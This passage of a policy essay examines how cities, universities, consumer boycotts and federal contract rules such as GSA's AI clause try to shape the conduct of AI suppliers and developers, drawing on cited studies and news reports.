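According to the GovAI Coalition's *Government AI Coalition*, staff at the City of San José asked AI suppliers about privacy and data use, and the suppliers hesitated to answer. Staff at other agencies had the same problem, and about 50 agencies attended a first meeting in November 2023. By April 2026 the GovAI Coalition had more than 3,000 members at over 900 agencies, according to Government Technology's *San Jose City Council Makes GovAI Coalition a Nonprofit*.

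The coalition's best-known tool is the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions for suppliers. In *The Power of the Collective Purse*, Sharma and Adler (2024) argue that such a form can give small agencies bargaining power they lack alone. They note that state and local governments spent about $1.3 trillion on purchases in 2019, more than twice as much as the federal government. But that total covers everything these governments buy, so it's a poor guide to their importance as AI customers.

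Sharma and Adler's argument that asking together saves work is stronger. A supplier fills in the form once, the coalition keeps it in a registry, and any agency can consult it, including agencies that never joined. They report that members struggled to get FactSheets from suppliers individually and had more success as a group, though they give no figures. They also doubt whether the coalition can match the bargaining power of the largest technology companies.

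Free riding does little damage here, because another city that copies the form takes nothing away from San José. San José also wanted the answers badly enough to do much of the early work itself, as Olson would have predicted for a member with a large stake. Money is a bigger constraint. The city's chief information officer said that being a city project limited the coalition's fundraising, so the coalition is becoming an independent nonprofit. A $150,000 Packard Foundation grant is paying for the change, according to Macasero of The Mercury News.

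### What suppliers disclosed

In 2024 the GovAI Coalition set a goal of collecting 100 FactSheets within 12 months, but by October 2025 it had 39. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, analyzed all 39 and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public agencies. They write that hundreds of suppliers use the form, but the article they cite, by Sharma and Adler, contains no such figure. Some suppliers may have sent FactSheets directly to agencies, in which case 39 is an undercount.

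Two of the researchers scored each form from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (specific information), using a scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit. Suppliers did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. They did much worse on training data. Seven gave specific information, and another ten named the type of data but rarely explained how they had obtained it or which people it represented. The other 22 got the lowest score, including one that mentioned only "tens of thousands of images".

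The form also includes a question about how well the product performs. No supplier got the top score for performance, and 21 reported no results, although 18 of those mentioned some kind of measure. Others gave a number without describing the test. One reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", but an agency can't tell whether 90% is good without knowing how hard the questions were. Another answered that its product cut report-writing time by 70% to 90%. None reported results on a public dataset, so an agency couldn't use the forms to compare two products.

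The scores involve judgment, because the scale wasn't designed for this form and the two researchers had to settle some disagreements by discussion. But the suppliers revealed very little even though they had all chosen to take part in a disclosure scheme, so the rest of the market would probably reveal less.

### Why suppliers held back

Suppliers told Kuehnert and colleagues they worried about public-records laws, because a competitor could use them to obtain whatever a supplier wrote to an agency. Several saw their methods, such as how they had adapted a model or written its instructions, as their main advantage over competitors.

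Suppliers also saw the form as advertising. The coalition publishes many of the FactSheets in a searchable registry, and one supplier wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its entry. Some agency staff also read the forms as advertising. A finance specialist at a small city didn't care how the AI worked as long as it solved the problem. So although the public registry saves agencies the trouble of asking, it also discourages suppliers from answering fully. The coalition restricts access to some of the FactSheets, and comparing these with the public ones could show whether suppliers disclose more when fewer people can read their answers.

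The coalition also rewards completion more than quality. Suppliers must submit a FactSheet to join, and the coalition's reviewers mainly check that they have filled it in. A supplier that describes its tests in detail gets much the same listing as one that writes a vague sentence in every box, but takes on more legal and commercial risk. This is the problem of hidden quality again, because buyers still can't tell a careful supplier from a careless one even though they have asked the right question.

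Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the form works best as the start of a conversation. For example, one supplier wrote that it managed bias through mandatory human review, and an agency could follow up by asking who does the reviewing and what they look for. A city privacy specialist described a supplier that did its best with the form, imperfectly, because it trusted the city not to use the answers to catch it out. The researchers advise the coalition not to certify products on the basis of FactSheets alone, and agencies to add independent audits, trial projects or their own tests. The 39 examples are good evidence against relying on the form, but the evidence that conversations help comes from what a few people remembered, so it can't show how often a follow-up question gets a better answer.

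### Whether the questions reached developers

All nine of the supplier staff worked at companies with 200 employees or fewer, and one was their company's only employee. They sold products such as tools for evaluating proposals, analyzing surveys and answering residents' questions. Many such suppliers are integrators, so questions about training data are partly about a developer's model. The suppliers often couldn't answer these questions because the developer hadn't told them what data it had used or how it had licensed the data.

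Several suppliers suggested that the coalition let them pick from a list of common models, since "everyone is using GPT". That would make the answers more accurate, but suppliers would only name the model, and nobody would ask the developer how it had trained the model. Kuehnert and colleagues don't describe any case in which a supplier got new information from a developer, let alone a change to the model.

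Developers might not respond to the coalition because it would account for so little of their revenue. If all 900 agencies each spent $100,000 a year on Claude, they would bring in $90 million, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's yearly revenue. The same sum would transform a company with 50 employees. Pooling can therefore give cities real power over integrators while leaving them minor customers of the developers. To influence a developer, they would need a flow-down clause or the help of large integrators, such as Microsoft, that could ask on their behalf.

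Even from complete answers, a city would learn little about a developer's overall practices. The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* asks about a product's data, accuracy, biases and typical errors, because agencies need to know whether the product will work for their residents. It doesn't ask whether anyone tested the underlying model's ability to help with a cyberattack. The closest question is about the supplier's responsible AI strategy, and many suppliers left that box blank, gave a broken link or wrote that the work was still in progress.

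Developers want cities' business. Google has written a guide to AI for mayors, nearly 30,000 San Francisco city employees use Microsoft's Copilot, and Anthropic offers government bodies access to Claude for $1, according to Axios' *Google revamps AI playbook for mayors* (2026). A developer that charges so little presumably hopes for larger sales later, and cities could use that hope to bargain. But a very low price also makes it easier for cities to acquire a product without bargaining.

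### Purchases that bypass review

Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024 for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024). In a formal purchase, a city publishes its needs, suppliers send proposals, a committee scores them, and the city negotiates a contract with the winner. A FactSheet and extra contract terms both fit easily into this process.

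However, the researchers found that cities get most of their AI in other ways. An employee signs up for a free service or pays with a city purchasing card, a company or university donates a tool, or the city "piggybacks" on a contract that another government has signed. When a purchase is too small to require a formal process, the city generally accepts the supplier's standard terms. An IT director said departments in one city could spend up to tens of thousands of dollars with hardly any central oversight. Small purchases are exempt on the idea that they carry little risk, which AI has made less true. In one city, an employee used a free transcription tool that didn't properly get people's consent to collect their data and could have exposed residents' information.

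Suppliers also add AI to software that a city already uses. Six interviewees described trouble switching off AI features added to their office software. A form that a city sends out before buying software doesn't help when the supplier adds AI two years into the contract.

Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review that could cover free and cheap tools too. One had built it into the online system that handles all its purchases, so staff were fairly confident of catching everything. The coalition can recommend such a review, but each city has to set up its own and give someone the power to enforce it.

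The interviewees came from only seven cities, mostly large ones, and the researchers found them through personal contacts. The claim that most AI is acquired outside formal purchasing reflects the interviewees' impressions, since nobody counted the purchases. Smaller cities usually have fewer specialists and may well miss more of this AI.

### Refusals and answers that don't help

Many suppliers refused to give information to the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied. Some wouldn't complete a FactSheet, and others wouldn't disclose whether they would train on the city's data or how accurate their product was for different demographic groups. They often claimed the information was their intellectual property. The interviews took place while the coalition was starting, so they can't show whether its growth has made refusals less common.

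Cities that did get answers often couldn't use them. A privacy manager described asking suppliers for a standard measure of how well a model's predictions fit the data, but not knowing whether the reported value was acceptable. Staff wanted clear thresholds, but reformers had deliberately left each city to set its own. A shared form helps a city that doesn't know what to ask, but the city still needs an expert to interpret the reply.

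How a city responded when a supplier refused to share information depended on who had authority inside the city. One city's policy required an AI review and treated "proprietary" as an unacceptable answer to basic questions about performance. When a supplier gave that answer, the official in charge canceled the purchase. In other cities the reviewers couldn't stop a purchase, and many purchases went ahead even though the supplier had failed to meet the city's standards. Disclosure sometimes made a difference. After one supplier disclosed where its autonomous drones performed poorly, the city changed its rules to keep them out of those places.

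Information is also of limited use to a buyer who can't change the product. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in the early warning systems that colleges use to predict which students are unlikely to finish their programs, so that advisors can offer help. Colleges usually buy these systems under contracts that generally forbid them to inspect or modify the model. They can still adjust its predictions, and researchers have proposed several methods of doing so to make the results fairer.

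McConvey and colleagues tested six such methods with data on 168,550 students at a college in Ontario. They couldn't experiment on the supplier's model, so they trained a similar one and treated it as closed. It predicted success for 91.6% of international students and 75.6% of domestic ones. Two of the methods, as the researchers had set them up, treated the smaller group as the disadvantaged one, so they shifted predictions in favor of international students and widened the gap. Under one of them, the system wrongly predicted success for 77.3% of the international students who would not succeed, up from 56.3%, and advisors would have had no reason to contact those students.

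A careful college could catch that mistake by checking the results. But with the assumption corrected, one of the two methods stopped changing any predictions. The other cut the gap from about 16 percentage points to 9, but it missed more of the struggling domestic students. A third method brought the groups close to equality by flagging about half of all students. For a college with 15 advisors and 3,000 new students, that would mean about 100 students per advisor in the first weeks of term.

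These figures come from one college and a stand-in model, so they may not hold for commercial systems. The underlying problem probably applies to those systems too, because a buyer that can adjust only the predictions mostly moves errors from one group of students to another. To get a better model, colleges would have to demand changes from the supplier, and a shared questionnaire doesn't entitle them to any.

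### The universities' shared questionnaire

US universities have pooled their questions for longer than cities have. Their form, the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT), covers suppliers' security practices. By 2020 it had hundreds of questions in 22 areas, and about 23 companies, including Google, had posted completed forms in a shared online index, according to Campus Technology's *Toolkit Streamlines Vendor Security Screening Process* (2020). The current version adds questions about privacy and AI, according to *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* by EDUCAUSE, a higher education technology association that helps run the toolkit.

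EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT FAQs for Corporations* explains that the index closed in July 2025 because many of the forms had become outdated. Suppliers can still write their answers once, but they now give the completed forms directly to universities, and each university has to request a copy and make sure it is current.

The same could happen to the GovAI registry, perhaps sooner, because developers replace their models every few months. The GovAI Coalition asks suppliers to pledge to complete and maintain their FactSheets. Maintaining them would take continual work, and a supplier that is already listed has little reason to do it.

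Long experience hasn't made the answers easy to check either. EDUCAUSE's webinar announcement *Using AI to Analyze and Evaluate the HECVAT* (2026) notes that reviewing a completed form can take significant time and expertise, and that university staff have begun to explore using AI to do it. HECVAT has become a routine part of selling to universities, but there is no comparable evidence that it has led a supplier to improve its security or a developer to change a model.

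### From shared questions to shared contracts

Asking together has made questions easy to ask and answer. A town without an AI specialist can copy a good set of questions, and a supplier can answer hundreds of agencies at once. But somebody still has to check the answers, and a supplier that gives bad answers usually loses nothing.

Royall proposes addressing both through cooperative purchasing, in which several governments buy through a single competitively awarded contract. Governments already buy products ranging from staplers to cloud services this way. If cities wrote performance tests into such a contract, the results would determine whether a supplier could sell to all of them or none. The cities could also share the cost of testing, much as a certified company's customers all benefit from one audit. The GovAI Coalition has begun looking for products its members could buy together,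 though Royall called its early steps modest.

Sharing contracts without also sharing tests could make matters worse. By August 2025, members of the GovAI Coalition had submitted more than 100 cooperative purchasing contracts, and its Contract Hub helps agencies find one to piggyback on. Johnson and colleagues found that cities that piggyback often don't renegotiate the terms. These cities may get a right to audit the product if the first city secured one, but otherwise they go without it.

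The coalition has also written a standard addendum that requires suppliers to plan for AI incidents, fix them, and let governments monitor and audit performance. Most of the cities Johnson and colleagues studied intended to adopt only the parts of the coalition's templates that mattered most to them. That's reasonable for each city, but it means suppliers again face many different requests and can learn which terms cities are willing to drop.

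Purchasing law may prevent buyers from jointly penalizing a supplier. In a Q&A document published by the GovAI Coalition, a participant from Portland said the city's purchasing staff had advised that vetting AI suppliers can be illegal in Oregon because of rules on transparency and fairness to suppliers. An Oregon city might have to put its requirements into each formal purchase instead of relying on a list of approved companies.

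Local law can also help buyers. According to the City of San Francisco's *San Francisco AI Use Inventory (Chapter 22J)*, a city ordinance requires departments and suppliers to answer 22 standard questions about the AI the city uses, except tools used only for internal administration or cybersecurity. Such a law makes it harder for a supplier to refuse to answer. But unless the city also decides what counts as an acceptable answer, a supplier could still describe its training data only as tens of thousands of images.

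## Whether consumer boycotts change company decisions

Consumers can stop using a product together, even though individually they can't negotiate a contract with its developer or send it a questionnaire. In 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to stop using ChatGPT, and about five weeks after it started, OpenAI rewrote part of its contract with the Pentagon. To judge whether the boycott caused that change, we need to know how many people left, who else was criticizing the contract, and how much OpenAI had to give up.

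### From a donation to the Pentagon deal

QuitGPT began as a protest against political donations. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fundraising group that supports President Trump. A few dozen left-leaning activists in their teens and twenties launched the campaign in late January, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*. They also objected that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement was screening résumés with a tool that ran on an OpenAI model. They took inspiration from a video in which the marketing professor Scott Galloway argued that if OpenAI lost subscribers, it could unsettle the stock market and so put pressure on Trump.

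The Pentagon's dealings with AI companies brought QuitGPT a much larger audience. On February 27, the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic broke down because Anthropic wouldn't let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Within hours, OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon. Farrant reports in *'Cancel ChatGPT'* that QuitGPT accused OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of agreeing to "killer robots and mass surveillance". On February 28, Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded app in the US, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*.

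OpenAI announced the amended terms on March 2, a day before the campaign's protest outside OpenAI's headquarters. The protest itself can't have caused the amendment, though OpenAI may have known it was coming.

### What OpenAI changed in the contract

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains both the original wording and the additions. "Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.

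| | Terms published on February 28 | After March 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information | No intentional domestic surveillance |
| Personal data bought from companies | Not mentioned | Covered explicitly |
| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA | No exclusion | Would need a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent control by AI where law or policy requires a human | Same |
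| Other uses | "All lawful purposes" | Same |

The most important addition is a clause that forbids deliberately tracking Americans with data that anyone can buy. The first version covered only private information. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) points out that this left out location records, browsing histories and financial details from data brokers.

The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" may leave another gap, since an agency that collected Americans' data while watching foreigners could argue that it hadn't meant to collect it. The exclusion of the NSA also looks weaker than the rest, because OpenAI reported it as an assurance from the Pentagon and didn't include it in the clauses it quoted. When Axios published its story, the two sides had agreed on the new language but hadn't signed it.

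Still, criticism from some source led OpenAI to change the contract's terms, not just describe them more favorably. On February 28, OpenAI said it was confident that the contract, the law and its own technical controls already ruled out mass surveillance. Two days later, it had the Pentagon's agreement to a restriction that the first version didn't contain.

### How many people left

US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% on Saturday, February 28, compared with the day before, according to estimates from the app analytics firm Sensor Tower in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). Over the first four days of the backlash, uninstalls averaged 200% above the previous month's level.

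A rise of 295% means nearly four times as many uninstalls as on Friday, but Sensor Tower didn't publish the number for Friday. Saturday's total would have been 7,900 if 2,000 Americans had deleted the app on Friday, or 79,000 if 20,000 had. Even the true count wouldn't show how much money OpenAI lost, because many of these people used the free version, and deleting an app doesn't cancel a subscription.

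Sensor Tower's usage figures are more informative. The number of Americans using the ChatGPT app fell by 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but it was only 2% lower than a week earlier, so much of the fall was probably the normal weekend dip. Website visits fell more, by 17% from the previous Sunday. Worldwide, daily use of the app rose by 3% on Monday.

QuitGPT's own count grew quickly, partly because it included people who hadn't canceled ChatGPT. About 17,000 people had signed up on its website in mid-February, but Dagens' *'GoodbyeGPT' campaign claims 700,000 users are abandoning ChatGPT* (2026) found far more pledges there that same month. By early March the campaign claimed 2.5 million. According to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026), this covered people who had canceled, people who had promised to stop using ChatGPT, and people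 who had only shared news of the boycott. By June the campaign claimed four million, a figure it based on signatures, social media shares and app data, according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (2026).

ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users at the time of the deal. If all 2.5 million had left, ChatGPT would have lost less than 0.3% of its weekly users.

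The organizers' estimate of cancellations is much lower. In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose information, they said they had directly caused over 200,000 people to cancel subscriptions. Psst.org noted that it hadn't verified the figure. At $20 a month, 200,000 subscribers pay $48 million a year. The blog post *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (Alberto, 2026) puts OpenAI's 2026 revenue target at about $30 billion, so the loss would be less than 0.2% of that target.

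### ChatGPT's users in later months

9to5Mac's *ChatGPT user base surges 350% in 18 months* reports that, just before the deal, OpenAI said it had more than 50 million consumer subscribers and that January and February were on course to be its best months ever for new subscribers. The first month of the boycott, when it was mainly about donations, evidently didn't stop people from subscribing.

March was worse for ChatGPT, but it's hard to tell how much the boycott contributed. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of daily users among seven leading chatbot apps fell to 38.7%, its fourth monthly decline in a row, while Claude's rose from about 4% to 10%. Alberto puts ChatGPT's US share at 57% in August 2025 and 42% in February, an average loss of 2.5 percentage points a month. If the two sets of figures are comparable, ChatGPT lost a little over 3 points in March,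 which isn't much faster than before. More people also downloaded ChatGPT in March than in February.

The increase in ChatGPT uninstalls also seems to have weakened. Sensor Tower counted 413% more uninstalls in March than a year earlier and 132% more in April than a year earlier, according to Futurism. Some increase was likely anyway, since ChatGPT had many more users than in 2025.

In July ChatGPT was approaching 1 billion weekly users, seven months later than OpenAI had planned. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) attributes the delay to stronger competitors and the backlash against GPT-5, both of which slowed growth in the fall of 2025, before QuitGPT existed. ChatGPT still had "over 50 million" subscribers, the same round figure as in February, so subscriber growth may have stalled in the spring, and the boycott could have contributed.

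If ChatGPT's growth stalled, it later resumed. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on December 2 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying subscribers. The number of subscribers didn't necessarily double, because the new total includes business plans and the February figure didn't, as Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026) notes. But weekly users rose by a third in nine months. ChatGPT might have grown faster without the boycott, but nobody could tell from these totals.

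### Why OpenAI went back to the Pentagon

The small number of users OpenAI ultimately lost doesn't rule out the boycott as a cause of the contract change. When OpenAI amended the contract that Monday, it could see users cancelling but couldn't know that the cancellations would fade, so it may have worried about losing more. However, three other explanations also fit the events of that weekend.

Employees were the first. Almost 500 people at OpenAI and Google signed an open letter during the dispute, according to Townhall (2026). The Decoder reports that OpenAI staff publicly questioned the deal and that Altman originally wrote his message announcing the new terms to them. In it, he admitted that the rushed announcement of the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". A skilled researcher is much harder to replace than a $20 subscription, and employees could have read the contract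 closely, embarrassed the company and quit.

Press criticism best explains what OpenAI changed. The Intercept (2026) reports that the stricter terms followed widespread criticism that the first ones were vague. According to TechRadar, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said it had become clear over the weekend that the original wording left questions unanswered about new ways AI could make lawful surveillance possible. The amendment addresses that objection almost point by point. OpenAI could not have learned from users deleting ChatGPT that its contract overlooked data brokers.

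The Pentagon also had to agree, and it did so within days. Altman approached Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, to rework the contract. A Pentagon official then told Axios the new language showed that the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". If the Pentagon believed that, it gave up little by accepting the clause. It had also just lost Anthropic as a supplier and had reason to keep OpenAI. It would have been a much harder test of the boycott's influence if the Pentagon had refused and OpenAI had had to choose between its users and the contract.

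Most likely, critics inside and outside OpenAI found a real gap, the boycott made it more urgent for OpenAI to ask the Pentagon to close it, and the Pentagon didn't mind doing so. Public evidence doesn't show how much more urgent the boycott made it. The boycott and press coverage also weren't fully separate causes, because the press reported the surge in uninstalls.

### The demands that OpenAI didn't meet

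The organizers wanted much more than clearer wording. They told Psst.org they would end the boycott only after OpenAI's executives stopped donating to Trump and to the tech industry's political groups, and after the company refused to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. The protesters in San Francisco wanted a public and legally binding commitment against both uses, according to Open Magazine's *‘QuitGPT’* (2026).

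OpenAI partly met the demand on surveillance. It did not change the clause on autonomous weapons, but argued that this use was impossible because its models would run only in the cloud, not on the weapons. The organizers have since changed tactics on donations. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* describes their coalition of more than 50 groups, which asks politicians to refuse money from Leading the Future, a political fund that Brockman helped create.

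The amendment restricts how one customer can use OpenAI's models. It didn't change how OpenAI tests its models or decides when to release them, and people who stayed with ChatGPT got the same product as before. OpenAI did ask the Pentagon to offer the same terms to other developers, which could have extended the restriction beyond OpenAI's contract.

Most safeguards that companies and consumers ask for protect their own data. In the QuitGPT boycott, though, chatbot users objected to what another customer might do with the same technology to people who had never used it.

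### What happened to boycotts in other industries

Research on older boycotts also suggests that the number of customers who leave matters less than one would think. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) used newspaper reports to examine why some US companies boycotted between 1990 and 2005 gave in and others didn't. Companies were most likely to concede when a boycott got a lot of media attention, and the effect was stronger if their reputation had recently declined.

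In *Do Boycotts Work?*, a later summary of this work from Northwestern IPR, King calls media attention the best predictor of a boycott's success, ahead of the number of people who sign a petition or stop buying. The typical boycott has little effect on sales because people buy out of habit and those who join often weren't customers already, as in King's example of animal rights activists boycotting KFC.

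*The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) used boycotts from the same years to study two kinds of harm to a company: a fall in its share price and coverage in the national media. Demonstrations, celebrity support and the backing of an established organization all brought more coverage, but none affected the share price. Large companies were more vulnerable to both kinds of harm. Continuing coverage also pushed the share price down further, by nearly 1% for each day of coverage in the national print media, according to Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011).

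King cites estimates that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession. A boycott that no newspaper noticed wouldn't be in the data, so the success rate for all boycotts is presumably lower. A serious scandal also attracts reporters and gives a company other reasons to change, such as angry staff or worried investors, so some of the apparent influence of the press may be due to the scandal itself.

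"Some concession" can also range from a change in what a company does to a public statement of its values. When Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota in 2001 over an advertisement it considered racist, Toyota withdrew the advertisement and announced a 35% increase in its spending with minority businesses. When a Christian group boycotted Burger King in 1990 for sponsoring television shows it found offensive, the company bought newspaper advertisements declaring its support for "traditional American values on television". *Keeping Up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) studies this second kind of response, in which a company defends its image by advertising its good values. OpenAI's response had elements of both, since it changed the contract and surrounded the change with statements about its principles.

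OpenAI was close to an ideal target by King's account. It was large and famous, the boycott named only one company, and users had already been complaining about advertisements in ChatGPT and the loss of GPT-4o. The organizers were an informal group, which would normally have meant less coverage, but the Pentagon dispute was already front-page news. King's figure for share prices doesn't apply because OpenAI's shares weren't publicly traded, so the organizers' claim to have cut its market value by $1.5 billion is a guess.

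### A product that is easy to leave

None of the boycotts in King's data concerned a product quite like ChatGPT, which a free user can replace with another chatbot in minutes. During the backlash people shared guides for moving to Claude, as Fortune (2026) reports, and Anthropic had recently released a feature for importing another assistant's memory. QuitGPT counted on switching being easy. According to Common Dreams, it argued that ChatGPT's lead was fragile because ChatGPT was already losing market share and many of its users didn't know about the alternatives.

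TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* points out that people who have built ChatGPT into their work give up more by leaving than someone who changes brands of sneakers. In Kellogg Insight's *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?*, King warns that consumers have an "empowered voice but weak behavioral will". People can also install Claude without deleting ChatGPT, and Alberto reports that one in five chatbot users has more than one chatbot app.

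The rush to Claude was also smaller, relative to ChatGPT's audience, than it looked in the app charts. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's, according to Lee. Claude's daily users jumped by 10% on March 2, but even if all the new users had come from ChatGPT, they would have made up only about 0.17% of its audience.

Yet a boycott that barely affects a company's total revenue can still be large relative to the income from the decision it opposes. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year. If OpenAI's was similar, about 417,000 subscribers paying $20 a month would have had to leave for a year to offset that income. That is 0.8% of the consumer subscribers OpenAI had in February, and about twice the number of cancellations the organizers claim. OpenAI sacrificed far less by asking the Pentagon for a better clause than it would have by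 giving up the contract, so a smaller threat could have been enough to make it ask.

An organization that joins a boycott withdraws much more revenue than an individual subscriber does. The organizers say a supporter at the University of Edinburgh collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel a contract worth over $1 million a year, about as much as 4,200 ordinary subscribers pay.

Easy switching also makes it harder to know why people left. Alfred Stephen, a software developer in Singapore, was already annoyed by ChatGPT's coding and its long-winded answers when he heard about Brockman's donation and canceled. When OpenAI's cancellation survey asked what the company could have done to keep him, he answered that it should stop supporting "the fascist regime". He didn't mention the coding. A company that read thousands of such forms could overestimate the political motive or, if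 most people blamed the product, miss it.

Close competitors help a boycott only if at least one of them behaves differently from the company being boycotted. In February, customers had an unusually clear alternative because Anthropic had just refused the terms that people were angry with OpenAI for accepting. The break-ins that summer involved models from several leading developers, so angry users had no such clear alternative.

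## What governments obtained when they wrote AI contract rules

Unlike consumers, who can only press a developer to change its contracts, a government can write the contract itself. The General Services Administration (GSA) tried this in 2026 with a standard clause for federal AI purchases (552.239-7001). It published a draft on March 6, revised it on June 17 and issued the clause on September 28, effective October 19. The two drafts and the comments on them from companies and advocacy groups show what the government demanded and how much of it the commenters persuaded GSA to drop.

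### The order on "woke AI"

Part of the clause comes from "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", an order President Trump signed in July 2025. It barred agencies from buying models with "ideological biases or social agendas", according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Agencies could buy only models that followed the "unbiased AI principles" of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

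In August 2025 GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog from which agencies can buy products on terms GSA has already agreed. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reports that a GSA official linked the purchases to the search for models free of ideological bias. But OMB, the White House budget office, didn't tell agencies how to write the neutrality principles into contracts until December, four months after the three developers won their listings.

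Suppliers had a financial reason to oppose a vague definition. OMB called compliance "material to contract eligibility and payment" (Mondaq, *GSA's New AI Clause*, 2026). Under the False Claims Act, that phrase could let the government claim triple damages from a supplier that billed for a noncompliant model.

### From March to September

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), went well beyond political neutrality. It gave the government a license to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and stated that the system "must not refuse" an analysis because of its supplier's "discretionary policies". GSA published it a week after the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic broke down over similar demands.

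GSA added that the ban on refusals didn't require suppliers to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A supplier would apparently have had to switch off a filter that enforced its usage policy, but could have kept any refusals it had trained into the model.

In June, GSA limited the license to the purposes of each contract. It also dropped the ban on refusals, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation had opposed the lawful-purpose wording as dangerous. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower license and better protection for suppliers' intellectual property.

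The June license was still "irrevocable". The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, asked GSA to delete the word, partly because it might stop a supplier from cutting off a customer that misused a model. Mondaq (2026) reports three changes to the intellectual property terms between June and September, none of which restores the broad license or removes "irrevocable".

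The table compares the other main terms. It draws on the March text, on passages of the June draft in the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), and on accounts of the final clause from Mondaq, MeriTalk and Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026).

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
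|---|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to keep the model neutral | Supplier must ensure the model is neutral | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Foreign components | Banned | Incidental ones allowed if they pose no security or foreign-control risk | Similar, with fewer checks on open-source components |
| Companies behind the supplier | Supplier answers for all of them | Separate duties for four kinds of company | Duties for subcontractors that handle government data |
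| Human oversight | Summary of the model's steps, with reasons for choosing between models | Much the same | Summary of the steps the system records |
| Incidents to report within 72 hours | Confirmed or suspected ones | Those affecting any company that handles government data | Those affecting the model that may also affect government data |
| Suspending the model | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Same | At any time |

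The ban on foreign components was probably the least practical part of the March draft. Taken literally, it could have excluded almost any product containing open-source code, since programmers around the world contribute to it. The Coalition for Common Sense, which represents companies that sell to the government, objected to the ban in *Comments on Terms for AI* (2026). In June GSA asked suppliers to "maximize" their use of American models instead.

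Even that was hard to check, according to the BSA, because developers often build models by adapting or compressing older ones and don't record where each part came from. In September GSA stopped requiring suppliers to pass its rules on foreign control down to developers of fully open models, who publish the training data and code as well as the weights. PSC had asked for relief for developers of open-weight models, but GSA didn't extend the exception to them.

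GSA's neutrality requirements became stricter before they became more lenient. The June draft required suppliers to ensure that a model was truthful and nonpartisan. It listed the choice of training data, fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and system prompts (standing instructions to the model) as ways a supplier might introduce partisan judgments. However, GSA removed a phrase that gave "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of ideological dogma.

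Sellers replied that nobody could keep such a promise. The Coalition for Common Sense pointed out that every current language model sometimes gets facts wrong, and that GSA offered no objective test of whether a model was "neutral". The BSA saw a contradiction in requiring suppliers to reduce bias while seeming to forbid them to filter a model's answers. Four civil liberties and technology groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, also objected, according to *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026).

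GSA replaced the neutrality rule with a duty to make reasonable efforts toward accuracy. Jessica Tillipman, a government contracts scholar, responded with "Hallelujah" and said the changes reflected how unworkable the neutrality requirement was, both technically and contractually. But GSA couldn't drop the subject while Trump's order was in force. Agencies can still ask how a supplier tests its model against the "unbiased AI principles", and they can run their own tests for "unsolicited ideological content". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an official could still use the accuracy requirement to push a political agenda, though with less room than before.

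### Who got what they asked for

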